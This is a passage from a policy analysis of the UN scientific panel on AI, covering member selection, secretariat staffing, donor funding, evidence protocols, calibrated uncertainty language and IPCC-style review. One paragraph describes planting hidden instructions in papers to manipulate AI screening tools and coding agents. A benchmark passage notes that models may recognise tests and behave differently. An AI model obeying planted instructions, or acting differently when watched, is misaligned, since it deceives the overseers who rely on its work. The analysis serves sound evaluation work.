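- **March.** The next draft had 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General and 40 advisers elected by the Assembly, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*.
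- **May.** An appointment committee of 20 would choose a panel of 40. Member states would nominate and elect half the committee and the Secretary-General would appoint the other half, as CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* reported.
- **June.** The committee disappeared. Negotiators at the UN General Assembly gave the list to the Secretary-General, who was to give "due consideration" to nominations from states and from others. A later draft added a limit of two members per nationality. The Group of 77 still could not support the text, Global Partners Digital (2025) reported.
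- **July.** The fourth revision at the UN General Assembly dropped both the reference to state nominations and the nationality limit.
- **August.** Both came back in the final text, while nominations from others did not.

When the Assembly adopted the resolution, the Group of 77 stressed that it had sought "meaningful participation in nomination processes". It got something weaker, since the Secretary-General must consider governments' nominees but can reject them all.

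The UN panel's open call and limit of two members per nationality were probably better for developing countries than they looked. Nominating experts takes staff and contacts, and rich or large countries have more of both. By 2022, France had made 239 nominations to IPBES, China 217, the United States 165, Kenya 26 and Viet Nam one. A large foreign ministry gains much less from its size under the UN panel's rules. By a generous count that includes Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, 21 of the panel's 40 members are from developing countries. The IPCC reached about the same share with nominations from governments and observers, so that system can also produce a balanced list if the selectors work at it.

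The argument from legitimacy is also stronger for a whole panel than for a working group. Governments want to recognise somebody on a panel of 40. They seem to have little reason to need a nominee among the six people who draft a brief on a software break-in, because that work depends on understanding the logs.

### Worked example: 40 members in seven groups

If each of the UN panel's 40 members served on two of its seven working groups, and places were divided evenly, each group would have 11 or 12 members, about twice as many as if each member served on only one.

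Double membership also helps with coordination. Each member who sits on two groups connects one of the 21 pairs of groups. With 40 members, 19 pairs could share two people and the other two pairs could share one. No group would then have to read another's drafts to find out what it was writing. In practice, members' preferences would spread them less evenly across the pairs, and everyone would have an extra meeting each week.

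But giving members a place in a second group adds no knowledge to the panel. If the panel's only economist joins the economics group, that group has one economist among six people. When the number of places doubles, it has one among 11 or 12, and the economist also has to work in another group. A matrix like the ozone panel's makes the shortages easy to see. This one is based on the members' published biographies, and the last column is a judgement of the fewest people who could cover the gaps.

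| Working group | Skills the panel has | Skills in short supply | Outside contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI science | Most of the membership | None obvious | 0 |
| Societal applications | Natural sciences, health | Education, agriculture | 2 |
| Economic implications | One economist | Labour, trade and development economics | 3 |
| Security, systems and environment | Cybersecurity, cloud computing | Energy use and hardware supply chains | 1 |
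| Human rights, information and democracy | Journalism, ethics | Human rights law, political science | 2 |
| Flourishing, autonomy and child safety | Philosophy, children's rights | Clinical psychology | 1 |
| Management, governance and reliability | Responsible AI, AI governance | Experience of enforcing regulations | 1 |

Ten people would cover the most serious gaps in expertise. Bengio told the Assembly in June that the panel might set up a way to consult outsiders, according to the United Nations transcript. The contributing authors at IPBES are a workable model. A lead author asks them for text, a graph or data for one part of a chapter. They need no formal nomination and do not see all of the team's correspondence, and the report lists them only if the team uses their work.

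The UN also has an unusually good source of candidates in the CVs of the about 2,560 people who applied to the panel and were not selected. Many must be specialists who were passed over because their country already had two members or because the panel needed someone from another region. With their permission, the secretariat could search those CVs for a labour economist in an afternoon. IPBES does something similar when it encourages nominees it has not selected to review drafts.

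Contributors should not help decide the final text, since the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members to do that. The panel should also name each contributor next to the passages they worked on. The EU asked in June how the panel would avoid bias in its informal consultations, and readers can't judge that without knowing whom it consulted.

Adding three contributors would expand an economics group from 12 people to 15. Four of the 15 would be economists, which is still few for a chapter on economics.

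## Staff, money and members' time

The 40 members of the UN panel are unpaid and have other jobs. Even so, "producing reports isn't cheap", according to *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance*, a paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Staff are an obvious part of the cost, and they mainly save members' time. If staff repair the footnotes, for example, an economist can spend the evening on labour-market studies.

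### How much time the July report took

In about three months, the panel met for three days in Madrid and more than 60 times online, and most members had two or three meetings a week. If each online meeting lasted an hour, a typical member spent 26 to 39 hours in them over 13 weeks. Three eight-hour days in Madrid bring the total to between 50 and 63 hours per member, or 2,000 to 2,500 hours for the whole panel, not counting time spent reading studies and writing.

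Ressa told the General Assembly in June that every member had given far more time than they had expected, according to the United Nations transcript. Some of that time went to work that requires no knowledge of AI. The experts who volunteered as working group facilitators, circulating drafts and tracking the schedule, were also unpaid.

Bengio described the days in Madrid as crucial to settling the report's structure and scope, and asked governments to pay for more such meetings.

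### Work that staff can take over

Members have to judge whether a study is sound and what it supports. The resolution also requires them to commit to drafting, so they can't leave all the writing to staff. But staff can do much of the supporting work.

Experts tend to cite the work they already know. A staff researcher can search several databases with the same terms, remove the duplicates and give members a list that includes papers from outside their own circles.

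**Drafting and editing.** Somebody has to turn notes from six or ten people into a single text that uses each term in one sense.

The July report has 386 numbered references. Some studies appear more than once, and two neighbouring entries give the same web address for papers with different authors and titles, so at least one address is wrong. At ten minutes per reference, checking the whole list would take about 64 hours, slightly more than a typical member spent in meetings.

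**Comment logs.** A staff member lists every reviewer's comment beside the authors' reply, so that none goes missing.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offers the executive summary on its website in all six official UN languages, but the full report only in English and French. The summary's statistic about new jobs omits the United States, and an official who reads only Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish can't check it against the chapter that states it correctly.

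### The UN panel's secretariat

At the end of the July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI named 21 people in its secretariat:

- Nine work for the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (the digital office). They include its head, Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the secretariat. The others handle coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications.
- Nine are rapporteurs from other parts of the UN: three from UNESCO, two each from the International Telecommunication Union and the human rights office, and one each from the industrial development organisation and the Department of Peace Operations.
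- Three are the drafters from the United Nations University.

A rapporteur usually takes notes at meetings and writes up the results, but the list does not give the duties of these nine. If they wrote up the working groups' discussions, they had some influence over what each group later thought it had decided.

The drafters answer to the panel on substance and to their university on administration. They must also keep to the secretariat's timetable and share their work with it. The digital office can therefore see drafts and press the drafters to meet deadlines, but it has no authority to order a change of wording. This separation is sensible, but it has a weakness, because the university, as the employer, presumably decides whether to renew a drafter's contract.

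### Why governments did not want one UN office in charge

Governments had hoped to avoid giving the digital office this role because of the rivalry between UN agencies over AI. Oweke traces that rivalry to shrinking donor funding, and writes that agencies lobby governments for stronger mandates at one another's expense and sometimes give advice based on self-serving readings of the rules. An office that ran the panel's secretariat would have gained an advantage over its rivals, and perhaps a way to promote its own views.

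Governments wanted the many bodies in the UN's Inter-Agency Working Group on AI to provide administrative and logistical help. The UN General Assembly then asked the Secretary-General to use "system-wide capacities" but did not name a lead office.

The digital office took the lead anyway. The *FAQ* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also lists "other substantive support as requested by the Panel" among the secretariat's tasks, which goes beyond the logistics that governments had in mind. The panel has to request this support, which offers some protection. Some office probably had to coordinate, since the panel had about four months to produce a report and a committee of rival agencies would have struggled with even basic logistics. But the fears that Oweke describes were about influence over the panel's decisions, and the choice of a coordinator doesn't show whether those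 fears were justified.

### How the IPCC and the International AI Safety Report arrange it

The IPCC separates administration from scientific support. Its secretariat, in the World Meteorological Organization's building in Geneva, organises the sessions, manages the trust fund and arranges travel for the experts the fund supports. The working groups' technical support units are based elsewhere. According to UNEP, France hosted Working Group I's unit in the sixth assessment, Germany and South Africa hosted Working Group II's, and Britain and India hosted Working Group III's. Host governments have generally paid for these units.

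The units carry out tasks for the co-chairs of their working groups. The authors prepare the reports. As UNEP describes them, the units write no findings of their own, but they support the "preparation and production" of reports, which could include a great deal of editing. The heads of the units also sit on the IPCC's executive committee as advisers.

Under this arrangement, the staff who work most closely on the text report to the scientists responsible for it, and several countries share the cost. But each group also depends on its hosts, so a government that loses interest in climate science could do real damage by closing one office.

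The 2026 International AI Safety Report lists 33 writers, including two lead writers and three chapter leads, and states that the team "jointly had full discretion" over the content (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Its secretariat has 14 people, nine at the UK AI Security Institute and five at Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. The report also acknowledges one person for quality control and formatting of citations and another for copy-editing.

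The UK government says that the secretariat organised the review of the first full edition and that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". Readers have to take this largely on trust, though it may well be true. The AI Security Institute is part of the government that commissioned the report, and it tests AI models itself, so it has a professional interest in how the report treats such testing. The list of contributors gives the writers' affiliations but not who paid for their time. It could easily include this information, and the project's own principles call for an open process.

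### A time budget for a 30-page brief

Suppose ten members of the UN panel have ten weeks to write a 30-page brief. They use 120 studies, write the first draft themselves and receive 180 comments from reviewers. The hours below are illustrative guesses.

| Task | Assumption | Members' hours | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly meetings | One hour each; staff need four for papers and notes | 100 | 40 |
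| Finding studies | Staff search and sift; each member spends two hours on the list | 20 | 60 |
| Reading studies | One member reads each for an hour; staff summarise it in half an hour | 120 | 60 |
| Writing | Three hours a page for members, two for staff to combine and edit | 90 | 60 |
| Reading the whole text | Each member reads two drafts, at two hours a time | 40 | 0 |
| Review comments | Ten minutes to answer each, five to log it | 30 | 15 |
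| Reference checks | Ten minutes each | 0 | 20 |
| Figures, layout and copy-editing | One week | 0 | 40 |
| **Total** | | **400** | **295** |

Each member works four hours a week, for a total of 40 hours, and the staff work takes about three-quarters of a full-time job. Without staff, each member would have to work about seven hours a week, which is a lot for a professor during term.

Members' hours may differ widely from the average. If three members do all the writing, as often happens in groups, those three spend about 61 hours each and the others 31. The estimate also depends on reading time. Allowing two hours per study instead of one would add 12 hours per member.

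The table leaves out translation. A brief of this length has about 12,000 words, so translating it into the other five official languages at 2,000 words a day would take 30 working days. That is 240 hours, nearly as much as all the other staff work combined. The panel could reasonably publish the English text first.

Having staff write the first draft would save members little time. It would spare them 90 hours of writing in total, or nine hours each over ten weeks, which is less than an hour a week.

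### When staff shape the text

Those nine hours have a drawback, because whoever writes the first draft largely decides what the members will argue about. Ten experts will probably correct a wrong sentence, but they may not notice that a study is missing. Staff who choose what goes into the draft have this effect even if they have no agenda.

In June, the British delegate asked how the panel had divided the drafting between panelists and non-panelists. Neither co-chair answered directly. According to the United Nations transcript, Ressa had already said that supporting staff had "clear and limited roles" and that the panel strictly limited access to its meetings and documents. She later added that drafting was collective and that any member could challenge the wording. These are good rules, but an outsider can't determine from them who wrote the chapter on security.

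It would help to keep a simple record of who wrote the first version of each section, who made substantial changes, and which member answers for the result. Most shared-document software keeps much of this history automatically. With such a record, the panel could find out how the summary came to give the American jobs figure without saying which country it was for, and whether a member or an editor had shortened it.

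Tucker and colleagues go further and ask for a "clear firewall" between the panel's scientific work and its secretariat, because the digital office has a policy mandate of its own. The drafters' separate reporting line is already a partial firewall. A complete one would probably require a secretariat outside the digital office. The General Assembly asked for secretariat support "within existing resources", so voluntary contributions would have to pay for new independent staff. That would make the panel more exposed to donors, even as it reduced the digital office's influence.

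A cheaper improvement would be to let the panel choose its drafters and decide with the university whether to keep them. The drafters would then have less reason to worry about pleasing anyone other than the members.

### When donors shape the topics

The panel already relies on donors. The secretariat thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and says the panel could not have done its work without them. Tucker and colleagues point out that the July report does not state the amounts or conditions of this support, or distinguish money from in-kind help. They also find it awkward that a panel concerned about concentrated power should depend on three rich governments and a fund "rooted in technology-sector wealth".

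A donor can influence a panel without changing any of its findings, by paying for a workshop on one subject and not another. The funded subject then gets a brief. The panel's need for money makes this more likely. At the session where governments proposed topics, Bengio also asked them to fund more meetings.

There is little sign of such steering so far. The panel's second brief dealt with capacity-building, which developing countries had pressed for, and none of the three donor governments represents a developing country. On 25 September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Four days earlier, the panel had published its brief on the break-in by OpenAI's agents, which a backer of OpenAI would be unlikely to have wanted. But this is weak evidence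 against steering, because a brief that the panel never wrote would leave no record.

Tucker and colleagues propose pooled or ring-fenced contributions, so that no government's money is tied to a particular output. The IPCC's trust fund works roughly this way. Member governments agree the budget by consensus, and the secretariat manages, audits and reports on the spending under the World Meteorological Organization's rules. A pool protects less well against donor influence if one donor supplies most of the money, since that donor can threaten to leave. Help in kind, such as a meeting venue, can't be pooled, but the panel could publish its estimated value and give the host no say in the agenda.

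Publishing the amounts is the easier step, and the UN General Assembly has arguably asked for it already. Its resolution encourages contributions from governments, companies, foundations and others, provided that they "are made public in the interest of full transparency". A list of donors' names may satisfy that wording, but readers can't tell from it whether a donor covered a minor expense or half the secretariat's costs. The resolution also doesn't exclude AI developers from the companies it invites to contribute. The panel would be wise to do so itself, since governments widely agreed, by Oweke's account, that it needed protection from big technology firms.

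Core funding from the UN's own budget would end the panel's reliance on private donors but would still be subject to political pressure. AEI notes that UN activities depend on money from member states, above all the United States, whose government has ordered a reassessment of all international organisations. The United States also voted against appointing the panel's members. Voluntary money from several sources may therefore be safer, provided the terms are public. Donors with no connection to the field will be hard to find. Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism by Tucker and colleagues, disclosed beneath the article that it too had received a grant from the Omidyar Network.

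## Finding and grading the evidence

Medical reviewers find studies using a **search protocol**, a written plan that sets where they will look, which studies they will accept and when they will stop. They write it before they see any results, which makes it harder to adjust the rules to favour a study that someone on the team already likes.

### A search that another group can repeat

The sample terms of reference on AI and jobs asked whether AI has reduced the hiring of workers under 25 in the most exposed occupations. A protocol for that question could be short:

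1. Search two general databases of journals, the main preprint servers, the working-paper series that economists use, and the publications of national statistics offices.
2. Use one fixed search string: ("generative AI" OR "language model") AND (hiring OR employment OR vacancies) AND (young OR "early-career" OR age). Translate it into the other official UN languages.
3. Include a study if it measures hiring or employment by age and compares more exposed occupations with less exposed ones. Exclude surveys of what managers expect to happen.
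4. Stop at the cut-off date, 15 January 2027.
5. Have two people separately copy the same details from each study: country, years, ages, measure of exposure, result, margin of error and funder.
6. Give each finding a grade and explain it in a paragraph.
7. Log every search, with its date, the number of results and the reason for each exclusion.

With the log, a second group can rerun the search and see whether it finds the same studies. The 2026 International AI Safety Report has 1,451 references, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but a reference list can't replace a log because it omits the studies the writers read and rejected.

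Copying out details (step 5) can prevent a wrong conclusion. In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI took the contrast between the American and Danish jobs studies as evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. That may be right, but the workers' ages could also explain the contrast. A form with a column for age would have brought this explanation to the drafters' attention.

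The cut-off date also protects authors from being faulted for missing later studies. The IPCC's procedure for correcting errors excludes anything that became known only after a report's literature cut-off. The 2026 Safety Report used evidence published before December 2025 and came out in early February. The UN panel promised only "the best available evidence at the time of publication", and its references run to at least May 2026. If a June study is missing, readers can't tell whether the panel rejected it or never saw it.

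### Living reviews

A **living review** is a systematic review whose authors keep searching for new studies after they publish. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research, developed the model, and Elliott, Synnot and colleagues (2017) explained the reasoning behind it in *Living systematic review*. The authors typically search every month. If they find nothing, they say so and change the date of the last search. They update the review if they find a study that could alter a conclusion, but they can wait if the study is small and agrees with the existing evidence.

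Keeping a review up to date takes a lot of resources, so Elliott and colleagues reserve it for questions that meet three conditions: the answer matters to a decision, the existing evidence leaves real uncertainty, and new research is likely to arrive. When a question no longer meets all three, the review team can stop updating.

The topic of AI and jobs meets all three conditions. A group could search for new studies every month and update its brief if one would change a grade, reverse the direction of a finding or supply the first good evidence from a low-income country. The UN panel has promised to update its July report "progressively throughout the year". That would help, but readers would also need to know the date of the latest search.

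This approach is harder to apply to AI than to most of medicine because AI systems change quickly. A pill tested in 2019 is the same pill in 2026, so reviewers can pool trials from different years to get a more precise answer. The best score on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95% by the time of the July report, and an average over those years would not describe any system in use. Reviewers of AI research therefore have to record the exact model, the date, and the tools and computing time it had. Their reasons for ending a review also need to include that the systems it covers are no longer used.

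### The number of papers

The other strain is the number of new papers. In September 2026, researchers submitted 40,363 papers to arXiv, the server where much AI research first appears. That was about twice the monthly number two years earlier. On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. In its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, it called the cap a stopgap in response to AI and complained of "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, Times Higher Education reported in November.

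Those papers cover physics, mathematics and many other fields. Suppose a broad search on AI returns one in ten of them, or about 4,200 a month. At one minute per abstract, one person would need 70 hours to screen them, and two people screening independently would need 140 hours between them. The previous section's time budget for a 30-page brief allowed 60 staff hours for the whole search.

The cap won't solve this, and it may scatter the evidence. A team that has reached it can post its next paper on a company website or another server, where reviewers who search the usual places will miss it.

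### What AI screening tools save and miss

AI can do much of this reading. The UN panel wrote in July that AI assistance can cut screening work by roughly 60% in some settings. O'Mara-Eves, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *Using text mining for study identification in systematic reviews*, found that text-mining tools might save 30% to 70% of the work, though they sometimes missed 5% of the relevant studies.

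Language models appear to find more of the relevant studies than people do. Cao, Arora and colleagues (2025) reported in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* that their system found 96.7% of the relevant studies, while the usual pairs of human reviewers found 81.7%. If 100 of the 4,200 papers are relevant, the system would miss about three and the human reviewers about 18. On these figures, requiring people to screen every paper would make the review slower and less complete.

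But an average doesn't show which studies a tool misses. The UN panel warned that AI works well in only a small share of the world's languages. If a tool misses three studies, and they are the only three from francophone Africa, the group loses evidence that it was supposed to look for under its terms of reference.

Checking a small sample of the papers the tool rejects can't rule out that it missed many relevant ones. Suppose the tool rejects 4,000 papers, and a researcher reads a random 300 of them and finds nothing relevant. If *k* relevant papers remain among the 4,000, the chance that the sample contains none of them is about (1 − 300/4,000)^*k*, which stays above 5% until *k* reaches 39. So there could still be 38 relevant papers among the rejects. To bring that number below five, the researcher would have to read about 1,800 of the rejects, almost half of the reading the tool was meant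 to save.

A quicker test is to collect 50 papers that the group already knows are relevant, including some in each language, and see how many the tool finds. This will somewhat overstate how well the tool works, since famous papers are easy to recognise, but it will reveal a serious weakness in an afternoon.

Some of the work should stay with people. The UN panel recommended assigning them tasks with high uncertainty, a strong dependence on context or a need for ethical judgement, as well as tasks that nobody can yet verify automatically. In a review, that means at least:

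- writing the inclusion rules and deciding the borderline cases
- checking every number behind a headline finding against the original paper
- judging whether a study's design supports its conclusion
- assigning the grade

Screening AI research with a model raises two further problems. A company's model might screen papers about that company's safety record, so a group should run a second model from a different developer on those papers. Papers can also contain hidden instructions to AI models. The UN panel cites a study in which attackers succeeded in up to 84% of attempts to manipulate AI coding agents by planting commands in the material the agents read. A screening tool is exposed to the same kind of attack because it reads thousands of strangers' files. The log should record the model's version, instructions and answers, because companies retire models and a second group may be unable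 to run the same one.

### Sources that no journal has reviewed

**Grey literature** is evidence published outside peer-reviewed journals, such as company reports, government papers and preprints. The IPCC (2018) permits it under rules it adopted after an error about Himalayan glaciers.

Authors should prioritise peer-reviewed work where it exists. They may also use conference proceedings and reports from governments, industry, research institutions and international organisations. Each chapter team must first review the quality and validity of every source, including papers that a journal has not finished reviewing. Newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources of scientific information, and blogs, social networks, broadcasts and personal communications are never acceptable.

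The rules also keep the evidence accessible. An author who relies on a source that isn't publicly available must send a copy to the technical support unit. The co-chairs give it to any reviewer who asks, and the secretariat stores it after publication. A source in a language other than English needs an English summary or abstract. The IPCC has also briefed authors on these sources at their meetings.

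An AI panel could not follow all of the IPCC's rules on sources and still do its job. Of the 17 references in the UN panel's July section on measuring AI, ten are arXiv preprints. Elsewhere the panel cites a Reuters story for the speed of ChatGPT's growth, an Anthropic web page for the abilities of one of its models, and a blog post in which Mozilla's engineers describe using that model to secure the Firefox browser. The IPCC would probably reject the Reuters story and certainly the blog post. But the engineers did the work themselves, and a journal article about it might appear two years later, if at all.

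An AI panel would do better to drop the ban on blogs and keep the other rules. Appearing on a blog is a poor guide to a text's quality. It matters more who produced the evidence, whether they describe their method and whether others can access the data. The rule about storing copies is, if anything, more useful for AI than for climate, because a company can change a web page after a panel cites it.

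### Evidence that developers produce about themselves

The best-informed source on a new model is usually the company that sells it. Developers typically publish a **system card**, a report on the model's abilities, the tests it went through and the risks the developer found. According to the UN panel, companies largely design the safety tests used to evaluate them, government experts mainly receive the data that developers choose to share, and assurance of safety depends largely on "developer goodwill".

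*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts an asterisk on any reference that a for-profit AI company published or whose authors mostly work for one. In its table of example AI systems, 31 of the 39 references have an asterisk. This practice is very useful and takes little effort, and the UN panel could adopt it right away, but the marking needs checking. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, has no asterisk, although most of its authors worked at Google. The paper on AlphaFold 3 has none either, although it came almost entirely from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs.

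An asterisk shouldn't lead a reader to discount everything equally. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A company gains less from admitting this than from reporting a high score in mathematics, so the admission deserves more weight. (Not full weight, since a warning about a model's power is also a kind of advertisement.)

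Benchmark scores need particular care. The UN panel lists several ways in which they mislead:

- A model may have seen the answers during training.
- The test may be too easy to separate a strong model from a stronger one.
- The model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

The last of these is the most awkward for a safety assessment, because a good result may then reflect the test itself. Reviewers who extract a score should record who ran the test, whether the questions were secret, and how much computing time and outside help the model had.

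In the autumn of 2026, two AI companies gave outside evaluators more access. On 15 October Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, much the same access as employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

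This is an improvement on system cards. The UN panel had pointed out that outsiders need deeper access to check some methods, such as those that read a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty. Evaluators inside a company may also notice problems the company did not think to test for.

The conditions still affect what a panel can conclude. If an evaluator finishes a report in December and agrees to hold it for three months, the report will miss a January cut-off and may not reach governments until the following year's assessment. A redaction does less harm when the evaluator marks the place and describes what is missing. An agreed scope is the hardest condition to allow for, because when a report doesn't mention a risk, the evaluator may have found nothing or may not have been allowed to look. A working group should log all three conditions beside the finding. It should also notice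 when several of its findings depend on METR, which now works inside both companies.

### The IPCC's calibrated language

Expert groups must tell readers how far to trust each finding. **Calibrated language** is a fixed set of words for doing this, each with a stated meaning. The IPCC's version comes from the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), and the IPCC kept it for its sixth assessment. In the fourth, the working groups had used different scales, and one had used no probabilities, so readers could not easily compare their findings. The UN panel's seven groups could run into the same problem much faster.

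Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate agreement as low, medium or high. Evidence is generally most robust when several independent lines of good research give consistent results.

They then combine the two into a level of **confidence**: very low, low, medium, high or very high. Confidence rises with both evidence and agreement, but there is no formula, and two teams could reasonably assign different levels to the same pair. The guidance does restrict when authors may use the scale:

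| Evidence and agreement | What the authors state |
|---|---|
| Robust evidence and high agreement | A confidence level or a probability |
| Robust evidence or high agreement, but not both | A confidence level or a probability if possible, otherwise the two ratings |
| Limited evidence and low agreement | Only the two ratings |

These rules don't cover three of the nine possible combinations, such as medium evidence with medium agreement, which are left to judgement. Authors should include findings of low or very low confidence only on matters of major concern, and should explain why they include them.

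Confidence is not a probability. For that there is a separate **likelihood** scale, which authors can base on statistics, models or a formal survey of experts:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | Above 50%, up to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
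| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

*Additional terms that authors may use when appropriate.

The ranges overlap, so something "very likely" is also "likely", and their boundaries are deliberately fuzzy. Authors should use "about as likely as not" when they have grounds for a probability near one half, not when they have no idea.

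Authors choose a scale based on how much is known. If researchers barely understand a process, authors give only the two ratings. If they know the direction of an effect or its order of magnitude, they give a confidence level where they can. If they can give a numerical range, they may also be able to state a likelihood. If they have enough information for an exact probability or a full distribution, they should give that instead of describing the likelihood in words. When they state a likelihood without a confidence level, readers can take the confidence to be high or very high. Some findings are so well supported that authors can state them as plain facts.

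Two further pieces of advice from Mastrandrea and colleagues would suit a panel that works by video call. They warn that groups converge on a view and become overconfident in it, so they suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion begins. They also ask for a "traceable account", a passage in the chapter that explains how the authors got from the evidence to the grade, so that readers can see the basis for a rating such as "medium confidence".

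*Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, calls the panel's language for uncertainty "highly specialised". An official who has not read the tables defining the terms will take "likely" in its everyday sense. A short key to the terms on the first page would help.

### How the two AI reports express doubt

Neither AI assessment applies such a scale to its headline findings. Bengio and colleagues write that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks", which could mean a probability of 60% or 95%. They are clearer about the kind of evidence behind each risk, and distinguish risks with robust empirical evidence, such as harms from AI-generated media, from those that rest on modelling, laboratory studies or theory. Each section also lists gaps in the evidence, and their report uses forecasts and scenarios for questions about the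 future.

The UN panel describes its July report as a "broad consensus" and lists seven areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions. That list is candid and easy to use. For everything else, readers have to judge the panel's certainty from ordinary verbs, which change between chapters. The panel writes in the executive summary that AI "may have reduced" screening workloads by roughly 60% in some settings, but in the body of the report that it "can cut" them by that amount. A drafter probably meant nothing by the change, but a careful reader will see two degrees of certainty.

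The jobs findings show what grading would add. Bengio and colleagues wrote that early evidence showed no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in certain exposed occupations. In IPCC terms, the second finding might be "limited evidence, medium agreement". An official reading that grade would know that a few more studies could change the finding.

### Worked example: how fast AI agents' tasks are getting longer

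In its executive summary, the UN panel estimates that task length doubles every four to seven months. It attributes this estimate to one study but gives no reference at that point.

The claim comes from a chart in the panel's chapter on AI science. The chart gives a doubling time of 6.6 months before October 2024 and 4.6 months since. The panel adapted it from an analysis of METR data by Epoch AI, a research group. The original study is *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which the panel lists twice, as a METR blog post and as a conference paper.

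The summary has therefore combined two periods into one range. An official would naturally read "four to seven months" as a margin of error around a steady rate, but the chart shows that the rate increased. The summary also rounds the faster doubling time down from 4.6 months to four, which implies growth by a factor of 8 in a year instead of about 6.

Neither METR nor Epoch AI sells AI models, so this is not a developer's claim about its own product. The panel also did not have to wait for formal publication. METR released the study in March 2025, and the panel dates the conference version to 2026. At the faster rate, the length of the tasks would have doubled about twice between the two versions.

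**What it measures.** METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the tasks to AI agents. For each model it fitted a curve of roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's **time horizon**, *h*, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon doesn't measure how long the AI works, which may be a few minutes.

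Succeeding half the time is a low standard for most jobs. If *b* is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at least 80% of the time only on tasks of half an hour or less. This probably explains why Bengio and colleagues, who counted only tasks that agents complete "reliably", gave a figure of about half an hour while METR was reporting horizons of more than two hours.

There are fewer independent checks than citations, because some of the cited sources rely on METR's own work. Bengio and colleagues reported growth from under 10 minutes to about 30 minutes in a year, which implies a doubling time of at most 7.6 months, but they cite the same METR study. The UN panel also mentions RE-Bench, a test on which AI agents beat human researchers at tasks of up to two hours. METR built RE-Bench and used it in the original study.

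The best outside support for the claim that progress sped up is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines roughly 40 benchmarks. It rose by 8.1 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.3 points a year after that. However, the index doesn't measure the length of tasks, and there is no second group with its own tasks and its own timings of people.

The highest mark on the panel's chart is four hours, but in February 2026, five months before the panel published, METR estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval ran from 6 to 98 hours. The top of that interval is about 16 times the bottom, or four doublings. At 4.6 months per doubling, that is about a year and a half of progress, so the test could not distinguish between models that far apart. METR had nearly run out of tasks hard enough for the best agents. The new estimate gives no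 sign of a slowdown, but the measure had become too imprecise to show when the next doubling occurs.

**The grade.** The evidence is medium, because one careful series of measurements carries most of the weight. Agreement is high, since the partial checks point the same way. That combination allows a confidence level, and medium seems right. A likelihood term would need a margin of error for each doubling time, which the panel's chart doesn't give. The finding could read:

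METR measures the length of a software task by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. The length of tasks that leading AI agents complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months until October 2024, and about every five months from then until late 2025 (*medium confidence*). Estimates for 2026 suggest continued rapid growth but are too imprecise to give a rate (*limited evidence, high agreement*). These results may not apply to other kinds of work.

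The new version is about three times as long as the original, and somebody will want to cut it for the executive summary. The change of pace is the part to keep, because a ministry that plans around a doubling time of seven months when the true figure is 4.6 will expect tasks to grow about elevenfold in two years instead of about 37-fold.

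## Reviewing drafts and correcting errors

Outside reviewers can catch mistakes before publication. A reviewer who compared the July report's summary with its chart would probably have noticed that "four to seven months" merged two different periods. Review doesn't catch every error, however. The IPCC has the most elaborate review of any of these bodies, yet it still published a famous error about Himalayan glaciers.

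### The IPCC's review rounds

Each main report goes through three rounds of review, which the IPCC (2024) describes in a fact sheet. The IPCC's procedures (2013) set the minimum lengths of these rounds.

1. Experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks and never for less than six unless governments agree.
2. The authors revise the draft and add a Summary for Policymakers. Experts and governments then review both, normally for at least eight weeks.
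3. The authors revise again, and governments send written comments on the summary before they meet to approve it line by line.

Anyone can register as an expert reviewer of IPCC drafts by declaring their own expertise. Pearce (2012) did so, as did a blogger sceptical of climate science. Open registration brings in some poor comments, but it also makes it hard for critics to complain that the IPCC shut them out.

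IPCC reviewers promise not to quote or circulate the drafts. The authors must answer in writing every comment on the first two drafts. When the final report comes out, the IPCC publishes those drafts, all the comments and replies, and the reviewers' names.

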